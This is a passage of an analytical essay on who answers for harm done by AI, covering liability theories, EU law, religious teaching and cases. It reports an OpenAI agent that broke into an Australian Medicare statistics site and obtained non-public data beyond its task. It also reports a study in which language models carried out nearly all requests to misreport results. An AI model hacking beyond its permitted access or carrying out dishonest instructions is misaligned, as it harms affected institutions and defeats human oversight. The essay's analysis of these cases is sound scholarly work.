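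Kiener also challenges people who believe in responsibility gaps to explain why anyone would still need blame, except where an investigation found fault, if there were a fair way to make people answer for harm. Danaher's work suggests one reply, that bereaved families often want more than an explanation, but their wanting it does not show that anyone owes it to them.

### An impossibility theorem

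Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle the matter with mathematics. They consider groups of people and AI agents whose members influence each other in a loop, such as a trader who reacts to an AI's trades while the AI reacts to hers. They ask how to divide responsibility for an outcome *o* that the loop produces. Writing ρᵢ for the share that goes to participant *i*, they lay down four axioms:

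1. **Attributability:** if ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0. CEᵢ is the effect of *i*'s action on the probability of *o*, so only those who made a difference bear responsibility.
2. **Foreseeability:** ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ. Here κᵢ is the probability of *o*, given what *i* did and what *i* knew.
3. **Non-vacuity:** ρᵢ ≥ τ for at least one participant, where τ is some fixed minimum above zero.
4. **Completeness:** Σρᵢ = 1, so the shares add up to the whole.

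They then measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One reflects how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of hers. Let Λ be the lowest result for any AI agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, nobody's share can exceed that figure either. In a loop of *n* participants the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), and completeness is impossible whenever

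*n*(1 − Λ) < 1, or equivalently Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. In their example of a future trading system, Λ is 0.70, so each participant can bear at most 0.30 of the responsibility. Together they can bear 0.90, and the remaining tenth belongs to no one. The proof does not use the third axiom.

The problem comes from the second axiom. Suppose a drunk driver had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone on her way home, and she did. The axiom allows her at most a thousandth of the responsibility, although no AI was involved. When people ask whether a death was foreseeable, they are asking whether she should have realised that the risk was too high, not whether the death was likely.

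The proof is also wrong about foresight. If the trader and her AI have lost money on nine days out of ten, she can put the probability of a loss today at about 0.9, even if she has no idea what the AI will do. So 1 − Λ is not a true upper limit on foresight, and the theorem does not follow without one. Tibebu and Shemtaga also say that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. To prove this, they would need to show that the participants have enough foresight between them, but their formula only sets a maximum. They tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups and found no exceptions, but as they acknowledge, this checks only that the model is internally consistent.

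Even if its proof were sound, the model would leave out the engineer who built the AI and the executive who bought it. It assigns no responsibility to anyone outside the loop, on the assumption that outsiders' actions do not affect the outcome. The engineer's and the executive's actions do affect it, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would trace the blame to them.

Completeness is the other axiom to give up. Kiener would say total responsibility can be more than one, because Carol and Dan are each responsible for the whole crash. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say it can be zero, because some harms are accidents. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom by arguing that a system that leaves responsibility unassigned looks the same as one that has failed to find the responsible people. But an investigation can establish that everyone took proper care, which is different from failing to find a culprit.

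They also consider weaker axioms. If the shares only had to add up to a half, the threshold for a loop of three would rise to about 0.83. If it were enough for the group as a whole to have caused the harm, the impossibility would disappear. They connect this idea with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, but the group would still need someone to speak for it. Under the original formula, the threshold rises to 0.9 for a loop of ten. Oddly, a company could therefore meet the theorem's condition by adding people to the loop, which is how the problem of many hands arises.

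### One death, two versions

Consider again the water company whose AI agent designed a controller for its pumps, and suppose the controller keeps learning from experience. During a January freeze it lowers the water pressure on the hill to protect the pipes, which stops the hospital's dialysis machines, and a patient dies. In one version, the company had tested the controller against the worst winter on record, but this winter was worse, and nobody had been careless. In the other, the company had skipped the winter tests to save three weeks.

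| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | No one is responsible, which is a gap | The company may be responsible for using the controller at all |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | The death was an accident | Those who skipped the tests are to blame |
| Kiener | Everyone who contributed must answer, without blame | Everyone who contributed must answer, and some may deserve blame |

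In either version the patient's family might want someone punished, as Danaher would expect, but there is a suitable candidate only if the company was careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also ask whether anyone can explain to the family why the pressure fell, and whether anyone at the company had thought about the hospital beforehand. Someone who extended Sparrow's view from weapons to water supplies would not have installed the controller.

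The theorem gives the same result whether or not the company skips the tests, because skipping them changes neither the length of the loop nor the controller's autonomy. If the controller and one human operator formed a loop and Λ were 0.8, each could bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, and 0.6 would be left over.

The philosophers disagree less than they seem to. They can all blame the careless company without having to blame the careful one. They disagree about whether the careful company still owes the family anything. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think no blame is missing, while Kiener thinks the people involved must at least come forward and account for what they did.

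But the family doesn't know which version is true, and the company does. If companies had to answer only after someone proved them careless, a careless company could keep quiet and pass for a careful one. So even someone who only wants to blame the guilty has a reason to make both the careful and the careless company answer.

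## How secular ethics and law decide who answers for AI

Courts and lawmakers had to decide who pays for harm done by employees, animals and machines long before AI systems existed. Some of their rules don't depend on finding someone to blame, so they can apply even where philosophers suspect a responsibility gap.

### Four rules and the reasons for them

Under a *fault* rule, a person answers for harm only if she intended it, knowingly took an unjustified risk of it, or was less careful than a reasonable person. The moral reason is that people should not suffer for harm they could not have avoided by behaving well. This makes fault the natural rule for criminal law, where a conviction condemns a person as well as punishing her. In a claim for compensation, however, the victim usually has to prove fault, and with AI most of the evidence is in the company's records.

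Under *strict liability*, a person pays for the harm she causes even if she took every reasonable precaution. The idea is that anyone who exposes others to an unusual danger for her own benefit should bear its costs. English common law traditionally held keepers of wild animals strictly liable. In 1957 a court made a circus pay for injuries its trained elephants caused after a dog frightened one of them, although nobody had shown that the circus was careless.

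In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares an AI company to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked. That owner is at fault for not locking the cage, but under the traditional rule she would have to pay for the damage even if the tiger had broken a good lock. The comparison therefore leaves open what a careful AI company owes.

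An employer also has to pay for wrongs that her employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called *vicarious liability*. She profits from the work, chooses and trains the people who do it, and can usually afford to pay. Extending this rule to AI agents seems natural, but it applies only when the employee has done wrong, and software cannot be negligent. A court could get around this by asking whether a human employee who acted as the agent did would have done wrong. It would also have to decide when an agent had stopped doing its job. Since 1834 English judges have excused employers whose workers went off on "a frolic of their own". That excuse would not cover an agent that breaks into a database to finish a report, because the agent is still doing the work it was given.

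*Strict moral answerability*, which Kiener developed and Baum and colleagues apply to AI agents, is a duty to answer to those harmed even when one was not at fault. The person who owes the answer may justify what happened, offer an excuse, or show that the harm fell outside her role or that her agent did not cause it. If she can do none of these, she should acknowledge the harm or apologise. If the secretary agent kept refusing a student, the student could demand an answer from the head of the research group, even if the head could not work out why the agent had refused. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, similarly argues that people who use AI owe reasons to those it affects.

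The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable for an action only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that she may have had that opportunity earlier. The head of the group could not foresee that her agent would leak this particular manuscript, but she knew that manuscripts can leak and could have taken precautions. This reply works for familiar types of harm, but it would not have made the inventors of CFCs answerable for the ozone hole, because nobody then knew there was anything to guard against.

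Baum and colleagues leave open who must pay compensation, so answerability can supplement the legal rules but not replace them. If the head of the group gave good instructions and the software failed to follow them, the software's provider may also have to answer to the student.

### What different moral theories would want

A consequentialist would choose the liability rule that led to the best results. Suppose a company runs delivery robots. Each robot earns €200 a year more than it costs to run, but causes an average of €300 in injuries a year even with every reasonable precaution. Under a fault rule, the careful company pays nothing for the injuries and keeps its robots, although each one leaves society €100 a year worse off. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the injuries, so it would withdraw the robots. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difference between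 the two rules in 1980.

The result depends on who benefits. If each robot also gave housebound customers €250 worth of help that they did not pay for, it would do €150 more good than harm, and strict liability would end a service worth having. A consequentialist therefore has to estimate the benefits of AI before choosing a rule for it, and might choose different rules for delivery robots and cancer screening.

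Kantians hold that nobody may use a person merely as a means, so they would refuse to punish an innocent employee to reassure the public, even if that worked. They could still accept strict liability for compensation, because making a company pay need not imply that it did wrong. Answerability should appeal to them most, because it treats an injured person as someone entitled to reasons.

Contractualists ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject, a test the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998. They compare the strongest complaint any individual would have under each rule. If a careful company's robot broke a pedestrian's hip, she might get nothing under a fault rule. Under strict liability, the company would have to buy insurance and perhaps raise its prices. The pedestrian has the stronger complaint, because she neither chose the risk nor profited from it. But strict liability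 might ruin a volunteer who had given her code away, and she could reasonably reject a rule that made her pay for everything others did with it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes a common mistake in assigning responsibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator nearest to an accident takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

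One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators thought the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Calling this "operator error" is accurate, but it leaves out the role of whoever designed the panel.

A harder case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

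Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But blaming only her would overlook Uber's part: it had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and relied on one person to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened. Baum and colleagues avoid this by giving each party a separate duty. The provider must supply a system that people can oversee, the organisation using it must appoint a competent overseer, and the overseer must do her job. A company that named an overseer to satisfy Article 14 would then still be responsible if it had given her an impossible task.

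### Cheating through a machine

A person may also use a machine to avoid blame she deserves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. In their first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent per point reported. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

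| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By giving the machine a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train it on | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate to a machine. About half did, and their results were very similar. People cheated more when they did not have to state the lie explicitly.

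The figure for the dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. The example data are more convincing, because half the participants chose a different set when they could have picked one in which every report was true.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But the machines complied far more often. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. In this study and a similar one about tax evasion, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests, although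 refusing cost them money.

The most effective remedy was adding an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most of the models. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also a few cents, and people might behave differently with a company's accounts.

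These results weaken the excuse "I never told it to lie." A sales manager who tells an agent to maximise revenue has chosen a goal that dishonesty can help achieve. Some human staff would probably have refused to mislead customers. By using a machine she may lose that check, so she has a duty to replace it with explicit limits and inspect what the agent does. Courts applying a fault rule should therefore consider what she had reason to expect from her instruction as well as its wording. Köbis and colleagues recommend that designers avoid controls that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret its instructions.

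### What changes for software in Europe

The European Union's main rule of strict liability dates from 1985, and it was unclear whether it covered software. A revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, explicitly does. It came into force that December but covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover older ones. Member states have until that date to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, victims there may have to wait to use the new rules, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on private companies.

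The main changes for AI are these:

- Software counts as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.
- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from its own updates, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.
- When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning.
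- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

Under the new rules, a company that develops a product for its own use counts as its manufacturer. The family of the dialysis patient who died when a water company's controller lowered the pressure would not have to prove that anyone was careless. If their claim were plausible, a court could order the company to hand over its test records, which would show whether it had skipped the winter tests.

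The liability is less strict than the name suggests. The family would still need to prove that the controller was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the careful company could argue that no controller could cope with such a winter. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

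The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data. It would not compensate someone whom a hiring system unfairly rejected. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025, so such claims depend largely on national law and the rules against discrimination.

### The Medicare breach

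On 19 June 2026 one of OpenAI's internal AI agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from government documents. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

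OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days.

OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI had developed and deployed the agent. The user was whoever set the task, apparently someone at the company. The table applies the general rules rather than Australian statutes.

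| Rule | Developer | Deployer | User | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | At fault if it should have expected such behaviour and trained against it | At fault if it gave the agent too much access or too little supervision | Probably not at fault for requesting research | At fault if its security was below a reasonable standard |
| Strict liability | Pays if the rule covers makers | Pays for the damage | Pays only if the rule covers whoever sets the task | Receives compensation, perhaps reduced for its own carelessness |
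| Vicarious liability | Does not pay merely for having built the agent | Pays, because the agent was doing its assigned work | An employer pays for an employee's wrongs | Pays for its own staff's wrongs |
| Strict moral answerability | Explains why training and testing did not prevent the breach | Explains the missing safeguards and the delay | Explains the task and its limits | Explains the weak security and slow response to citizens |

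In this case the first two columns lead to the same company, so it is clear whom to ask. It would be harder if a small firm had rented the agent, removed its safeguards and set it to work. The developer and the firm might then blame each other. Coeckelbergh warns that parties with an interest in avoiding responsibility will do this.

Strict liability would also achieve little here. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor, so there was not much to compensate. A company that paid only for actual damage would have little financial reason to report a near miss, even though others learn of dangers from near misses. That is a good argument for a separate duty to report. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and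 recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines.

Criminal charges face the opposite difficulty, because they usually require a guilty mind. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The programmer mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, argues that AI companies did intend their agents' hacking, because it was a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices. But a company can foresee a result without intending it, as a brewery can foresee that some customers will drive home drunk. If OpenAI knew its agents might break into websites and ran them without safeguards anyway, its conduct would be better described as reckless than as intentional.

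Avinash Singh, a lawyer quoted in Taylor's *Humans or robots?* (2026), says that no Australian offence covers harm by AI "without human intent or negligence". The government's review suggested a new offence of *failure to prevent*. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government has accepted the review's recommendation to consider such reforms and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

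This offence would still be based on fault, since a company that took reasonable steps would be innocent, but prosecutors would not have to show that anybody wanted the break-in. Much would depend on who had the burden of proof. Under Australia's existing offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, the company must prove that it had adequate procedures. A similar rule for AI would put the burden on the company, which holds the records.

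### Making the machine a legal person

Every rule so far depends on finding a person or company to hold responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it does harm, there may be nobody to sue. They propose making such an agent a legal person for limited purposes, so that a court could seize its money or shut down its software.

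One proposal treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be sued without having a vote or being conscious. Its best precedent comes from maritime law. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay those it has harmed. New Zealand used personhood for a different purpose in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognize its place in the lives of local Māori.

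Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable and hard to copy, which gives its owner a strong reason to come to court. An AI agent might have only $5,000 in its account after causing $2 million of damage, and copies of it might be running elsewhere. Lawmakers could require every agent to carry insurance without calling it a person. They could also require anyone who rents out servers to record the name of a human or company responsible for each agent, which might prevent most agents from becoming ownerless.

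Personhood therefore seems useful mainly as a last resort. When an agent has a known owner, personhood should make the agent an additional defendant without releasing any other, so that companies cannot use it to avoid responsibility. Personhood would have added nothing in the Medicare case, because everyone knew whose agent was involved.

Critics similarly complain that talk of AI "going rogue" or "taking control" makes it easy to forget the people who gave it access. Coeckelbergh cites research that found the media's framing of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016, served Microsoft's interests. In the Medicare case, people at OpenAI decided to run an agent without its usual safeguards and let it reach the internet.

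The complaint is fair, but dropping such language entirely would also mislead. As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in, and nobody in Canberra allowed it to see the non-public data. "OpenAI hacked Medicare" wrongly suggests that someone at the company chose the target. An accurate account has to separate the access people granted from the access the agent obtained for itself. Investigators can then ask who could have withheld the access that was granted, and whether that person had reason to expect the agent to obtain the rest.

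## How Christian teaching assigns responsibility for AI

Courts usually take up responsibility after a harm, when someone asks who could have prevented it. Christian writers on technology have more often asked whether people who hold great power are fit to use it. Romano Guardini, an Italian-born priest and theologian who taught in Germany, thought they were not. "Contemporary man has not been trained to use power well," he wrote in *The End of the Modern World* (1950). Pope Francis quoted the sentence in 2015, and so did Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, which is about AI. (An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching.)

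### Power without training

In a passage from *Power and Responsibility* (1951) that ISCAST, an Australian network of Christians in science, reproduces, Guardini argues that people resemble God partly in their capacity for power, so using it is essential to being human. But someone has to answer for how they use it. According to the Catholic Education Resource Center, he feared that people absorbed by technology would disappear into the collective and stop giving an account of themselves, and that the main loss would be responsibility.

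Jonas worried that people's foresight had fallen behind their power, while Guardini thought their character had fallen behind, a problem better forecasting would not fix. For example, the companies that sold leaded petrol in the 1920s had heard a plausible warning about it and sold it anyway.

Francis took up the idea in *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment. In a passage that Eureka Street quotes, he wrote that technology had grown without "a development in human responsibility, values and conscience". He called the outlook behind this the *technocratic paradigm*, meaning the habit of deciding personal and social questions by efficiency, control and profit alone. Care home managers with this outlook might replace the night nurse with motion sensors because the sensors detect more falls per euro. Their figures might be correct, but they would not have asked whether a frightened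 resident should have someone to talk to at night.

The paradigm resembles Ellul's "technique" and Heidegger's "enframing". Singbo's *Philosophical and Theological Contributions by Romano Guardini and Jacques Ellul* traces the influence of Guardini and Ellul on recent popes. The popes are less fatalistic than Ellul. Leo XIV holds that people can guide a technology, change it or refuse to use it, and that they are responsible for doing so.

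### Answering for delegated power

*Antiqua et Nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, applies this tradition to AI. It rests on the claim that, between a machine and a human being, only the human is truly a moral agent. Because people set a machine's goals, they must answer for it at each stage of a decision. Anyone who gives AI a task and follows its results is "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated".

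The Vatican also concedes that people may lose some of their control as machines learn more on their own. Matthias began from nearly the same observation and concluded that nobody would be responsible for some of what such machines did. The Vatican avoids his conclusion by basing responsibility on the decision to delegate, which people still control. The head of the research group chose to hand her mail to her secretary agent, even though she did not choose which students it refused.

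The Vatican wants regulation to keep companies and other legal entities accountable for the use of AI "and all its consequences", which would include consequences that nobody could have foreseen. This accountability makes better sense as a form of strict liability than as guilt, because the Church's moral teaching excuses people whose ignorance they could not have overcome. On this reading, the makers of CFCs would have owed repair for the harm they could not have foreseen, without being morally guilty of it.

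### The steps of the encyclical

Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and presented it ten days later. His argument about responsibility starts from the claim, in paragraph 99, that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". They therefore have no conscience and cannot bear responsibility.

In paragraph 104, Leo denies that AI is a morally neutral tool for which only the user is responsible, because technology "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". Suppose a bank's software turns down loan applicants who have moved house often, because its designers took a stable address as a sign of reliability. It will refuse loans to seasonal farm workers even if every clerk at the bank wishes them well. Feenberg made a similar point about steamboat boilers,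 but Leo's list is unusual in including the people who finance the technology. An investor who pressed the software company to skip its tests would therefore bear some responsibility too.

Because so many people are involved, paragraph 105 requires defining who is responsible at every stage. In the loan case, one person might answer for the choice of data, another for the bank's decision to buy the software, and a third for hearing appeals, so the farm worker would at least know where to complain.

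In paragraph 107, on alignment, Leo argues that making AI follow human values is not enough if a few people choose the values. This is his answer to the question of whose reasons a system should follow, which the tracking condition left open. A model that tracked its makers' reasons perfectly could still give them power over everyone else. Anthropic is one of the few companies that choose the values AI follows, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder, attended the launch of the encyclical, according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

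The Church has to meet the same standard. In August, Leo XIV said in *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (2026) that no single ideology or interest should dictate the values in AI systems. He also called the principles of Catholic social teaching "the sure criteria for discernment" in that speech, and an atheist might wonder whether the bishops want to be the few who choose those values. At the launch, Leo had said that the Church offers a wisdom about human beings and does not want to displace experts, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). That position fits paragraph 107 as long as the Church accepts that it will lose some arguments.

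### What "disarming" AI means

In paragraph 110 Leo demands that people "disarm" AI. He wants to free it from a mentality of armed competition that extends beyond weapons to business and the contest over what people think. Countries rarely disarm alone because each fears that the others will not follow, and AI companies give the same reason for not stopping. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might carry on. Appealing to each company's conscience separately would probably fail for the same reason, which helps explain why Leo keeps asking for international institutions.

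In chapter five he warns that technology which lets people attack without seeing a human face "lowers the moral threshold of conflict". That objection would apply equally to artillery, and some drone operators watch their targets' faces for days. His demand for oversight is more specific to AI. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI researchers and others on 30 October, Leo XIV (2026) says that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible". An officer with ten seconds to approve each name on a target list would have the authority to refuse, but her oversight would be neither effective nor informed.

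Good oversight would not make every weapon acceptable to Popes Francis and Leo. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, a weapon could pick its own targets and still be under meaningful human control. But Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and Leo urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November 2026 to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

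### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV uses two biblical building projects as models for how people might make AI together. In Genesis, people with a single language build a tower at Babel to reach heaven and make a name for themselves, until God confuses their speech. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court returns to Jerusalem to rebuild its ruined walls. Families and guilds share the work, many repairing the stretch opposite their own homes. For Leo, a new Babel would be a world in which "power, efficiency and control obscure the face of the human person".

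Nehemiah's story suits an argument about responsibility because its third chapter lists who repaired each part of Jerusalem's wall, so the city would have known whom to ask if a gate had fallen. The list even records that the nobles of Tekoa would not do their share. Genesis, by contrast, does not name any of the builders of Babel. But Nehemiah's story is an odd image of disarmament, because the walls were fortifications, Nehemiah told hostile neighbours that they had no share in Jerusalem, and his builders carried weapons.

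The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, rejects the comparison with Babel. Its *AI Is Not Another Tower of Babel* (2026) faults Leo for understating how far AI can improve people's lives and for largely overlooking policies to spread its use. The first criticism is a little unfair, since Leo writes in paragraph 161 that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including care and knowledge. But the second points to a gap in his account of responsibility. If a hospital turns down a tool that would have found a patient's tumour, that decision also harms someone. People who refuse to use AI should answer for the results, just as its makers do.

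### The case against legal personhood

In the October address, Leo said that machines are tools, not persons, and that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. People who were harmed might then have "to confront a faceless entity", as Marcus quotes him in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

Leo supports this by repeating that machines have no experiences, but that does not rule out legal personhood. Companies have no experiences either, and courts have treated them as legal persons for centuries. The danger to victims is a better reason, and it counts against any scheme that lets an AI system's makers avoid responsibility. It is a weaker objection to the limited proposal by Leibo and colleagues, which was meant for agents with no traceable owner. Someone harmed by such an agent might well prefer an impersonal defendant that can pay damages to having no one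 to sue.

### Protestant statements

No office can speak for all Protestants, so a statement has only the authority of its signers. The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, drafted a set of principles on AI that nearly 70 Southern Baptist and other evangelical leaders signed in April 2019 (Strode, *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, 2019). The preamble of the ERLC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes other people as "fellow image-bearers", meaning that they bear the image of God.

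Its third article, which Christianity Today quotes, approves of using AI to help make moral decisions but denies that people can hand over their accountability "to any form of AI that will ever be created". According to the article, God will judge only human beings, for their own actions and for those of the tools they create. This would close some responsibility gaps that no court can close, because a judge who knew everything each engineer had known and intended would always find who was at fault, if anyone was. But divine judgement does not compensate victims for costs such as hospital bills. The Catholic documents are more useful for that because they call for regulators and remedies.

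The evangelical signatories were also more open to military AI than Leo, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons. They thought military AI might protect civilians, and they asked for human oversight or review of any lethal action it carried out or substantially enabled.

In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting passed a resolution on AI. It urged Christians to help shape AI early instead of reacting after it had affected their churches, and called for human dignity to be central to any regulation. The vote gave the resolution wider backing than the 2019 statement, although such resolutions do not bind individual congregations.

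### What depends on faith

Much of this teaching has a religious ground and a secular one, and a reader can accept the second without the first.

| Claim | Religious ground | Ground a non-believer could accept |
|---|---|---|
| People must answer for what AI does | Only human beings have a conscience that calls them to do good | People chose to build and use it |
| Power brings duties to others | Human abilities come from God, who means people to use them in the service of others | Those who impose a risk and profit from it owe something to those who bear it |
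| A person's worth does not depend on what she can do | God made people in his image | Human rights belong to everyone, whatever their abilities |
| Nobody escapes judgement | God will judge every human being | None |

Only the last claim depends on faith alone. The third is harder for secular philosophy than the table suggests, because a theory that bases human worth on the ability to reason cannot easily explain the worth of people who cannot reason. The Vatican specifically includes the unborn, the unconscious and old people who are suffering among those who have human worth. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads a Vatican department, thinks Christianity has most to add here. The USCCB quotes his view that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements".

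The idea that people's worth does not depend on their usefulness would matter most in the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where institutions no longer need people's work. A government that valued citizens for what they produced would then have no reason to look after them. Anyone who accepts the idea, whether or not they believe in God, can explain why the government should still look after its citizens, but explaining this would not make the government listen.

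### If everyone is responsible

A teaching that makes developers, managers, regulators and users all responsible may in practice lead none of them to act, because each can agree that responsibility is shared and wait for the others. This is the problem of many hands again, and a moral appeal to everybody could make it worse.

Leo's demand for defined responsibilities at every stage is a partial answer, and Kiener would add that one person's responsibility does not shrink because others are also responsible. Neither point establishes who should act first, but the principle of *subsidiarity* in Catholic social teaching could. It holds that a larger body should leave to a smaller one whatever the smaller one can do for itself, and should help with the rest. The Vatican invokes this principle when discussing who should manage AI, but does not work through a case.

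Subsidiarity assigns a task to the lowest level that can actually perform it. In the case of the water company whose controller cut off the dialysis machines, it might require the manager to find out that the hospital depended on steady pressure, since she was best placed to ask. The AI agent's provider would have to test for faults that no customer could detect. The regulator would have to decide how severe a winter every company must prepare for, because one company acting alone might lose money by being careful. Subsidiarity also gives some protection to operators in Elish's moral crumple zones, since an operator with a misleading control panel could not perform the task.

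### Whether machines have to be mindless

Vatican writers tend to describe AI's limits very confidently. In *AI*, an editorial in the Vatican's newspaper, Tornielli (2025) writes that AI "performs tasks, but it does not think". The Vatican itself calls AI "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework" and mentions surprising insights as a mark of human intelligence. That last point is less convincing now that Claude has done much of the work on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

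A system might have mathematical insight without being able to feel pain. But philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever have experiences, and whether a moral agent needs them. Someone who thinks that moral agency consists in grasping moral reasons and acting on them will ask why it requires a body. The documents also differ in how strong their claims are. The Vatican writes at one point that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for change, whereas the evangelicals ruled it out for every future system.

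The most important conclusion, that the people who build and deploy an AI system must answer for it, would hold even if the system became a moral agent. Employers are already vicariously liable for staff who are moral agents themselves. Leo would just have to give up the claim that *only* people can be responsible, and perhaps his opposition to rights for machines.

### From exhortation to policy

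The economist Daron Acemoglu welcomed the encyclical, but in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (Acemoglu, 2026) he complains that Leo never challenges the industry's basic aim of imitating people and automating what they do. He would prefer AI that does what people can't, so that nurses could consult it about symptoms and electricians about faults. The essay, also published in Arab News as *World must carefully consider AI's purpose*, ends with a call for antitrust action, public investment in AI that complements workers, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for people over their data.

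The design choice Acemoglu raises affects responsibility as well as jobs. A nurse who uses AI to interpret symptoms can explain the decision, but if the hospital replaces her, it has to assign responsibility for a stage at which no person was present. His remedy may have a drawback, though, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI was better than a person at a task, adding the person made the results worse on average. A hospital might therefore have to choose between fewer mistakes and having someone to answer for them.

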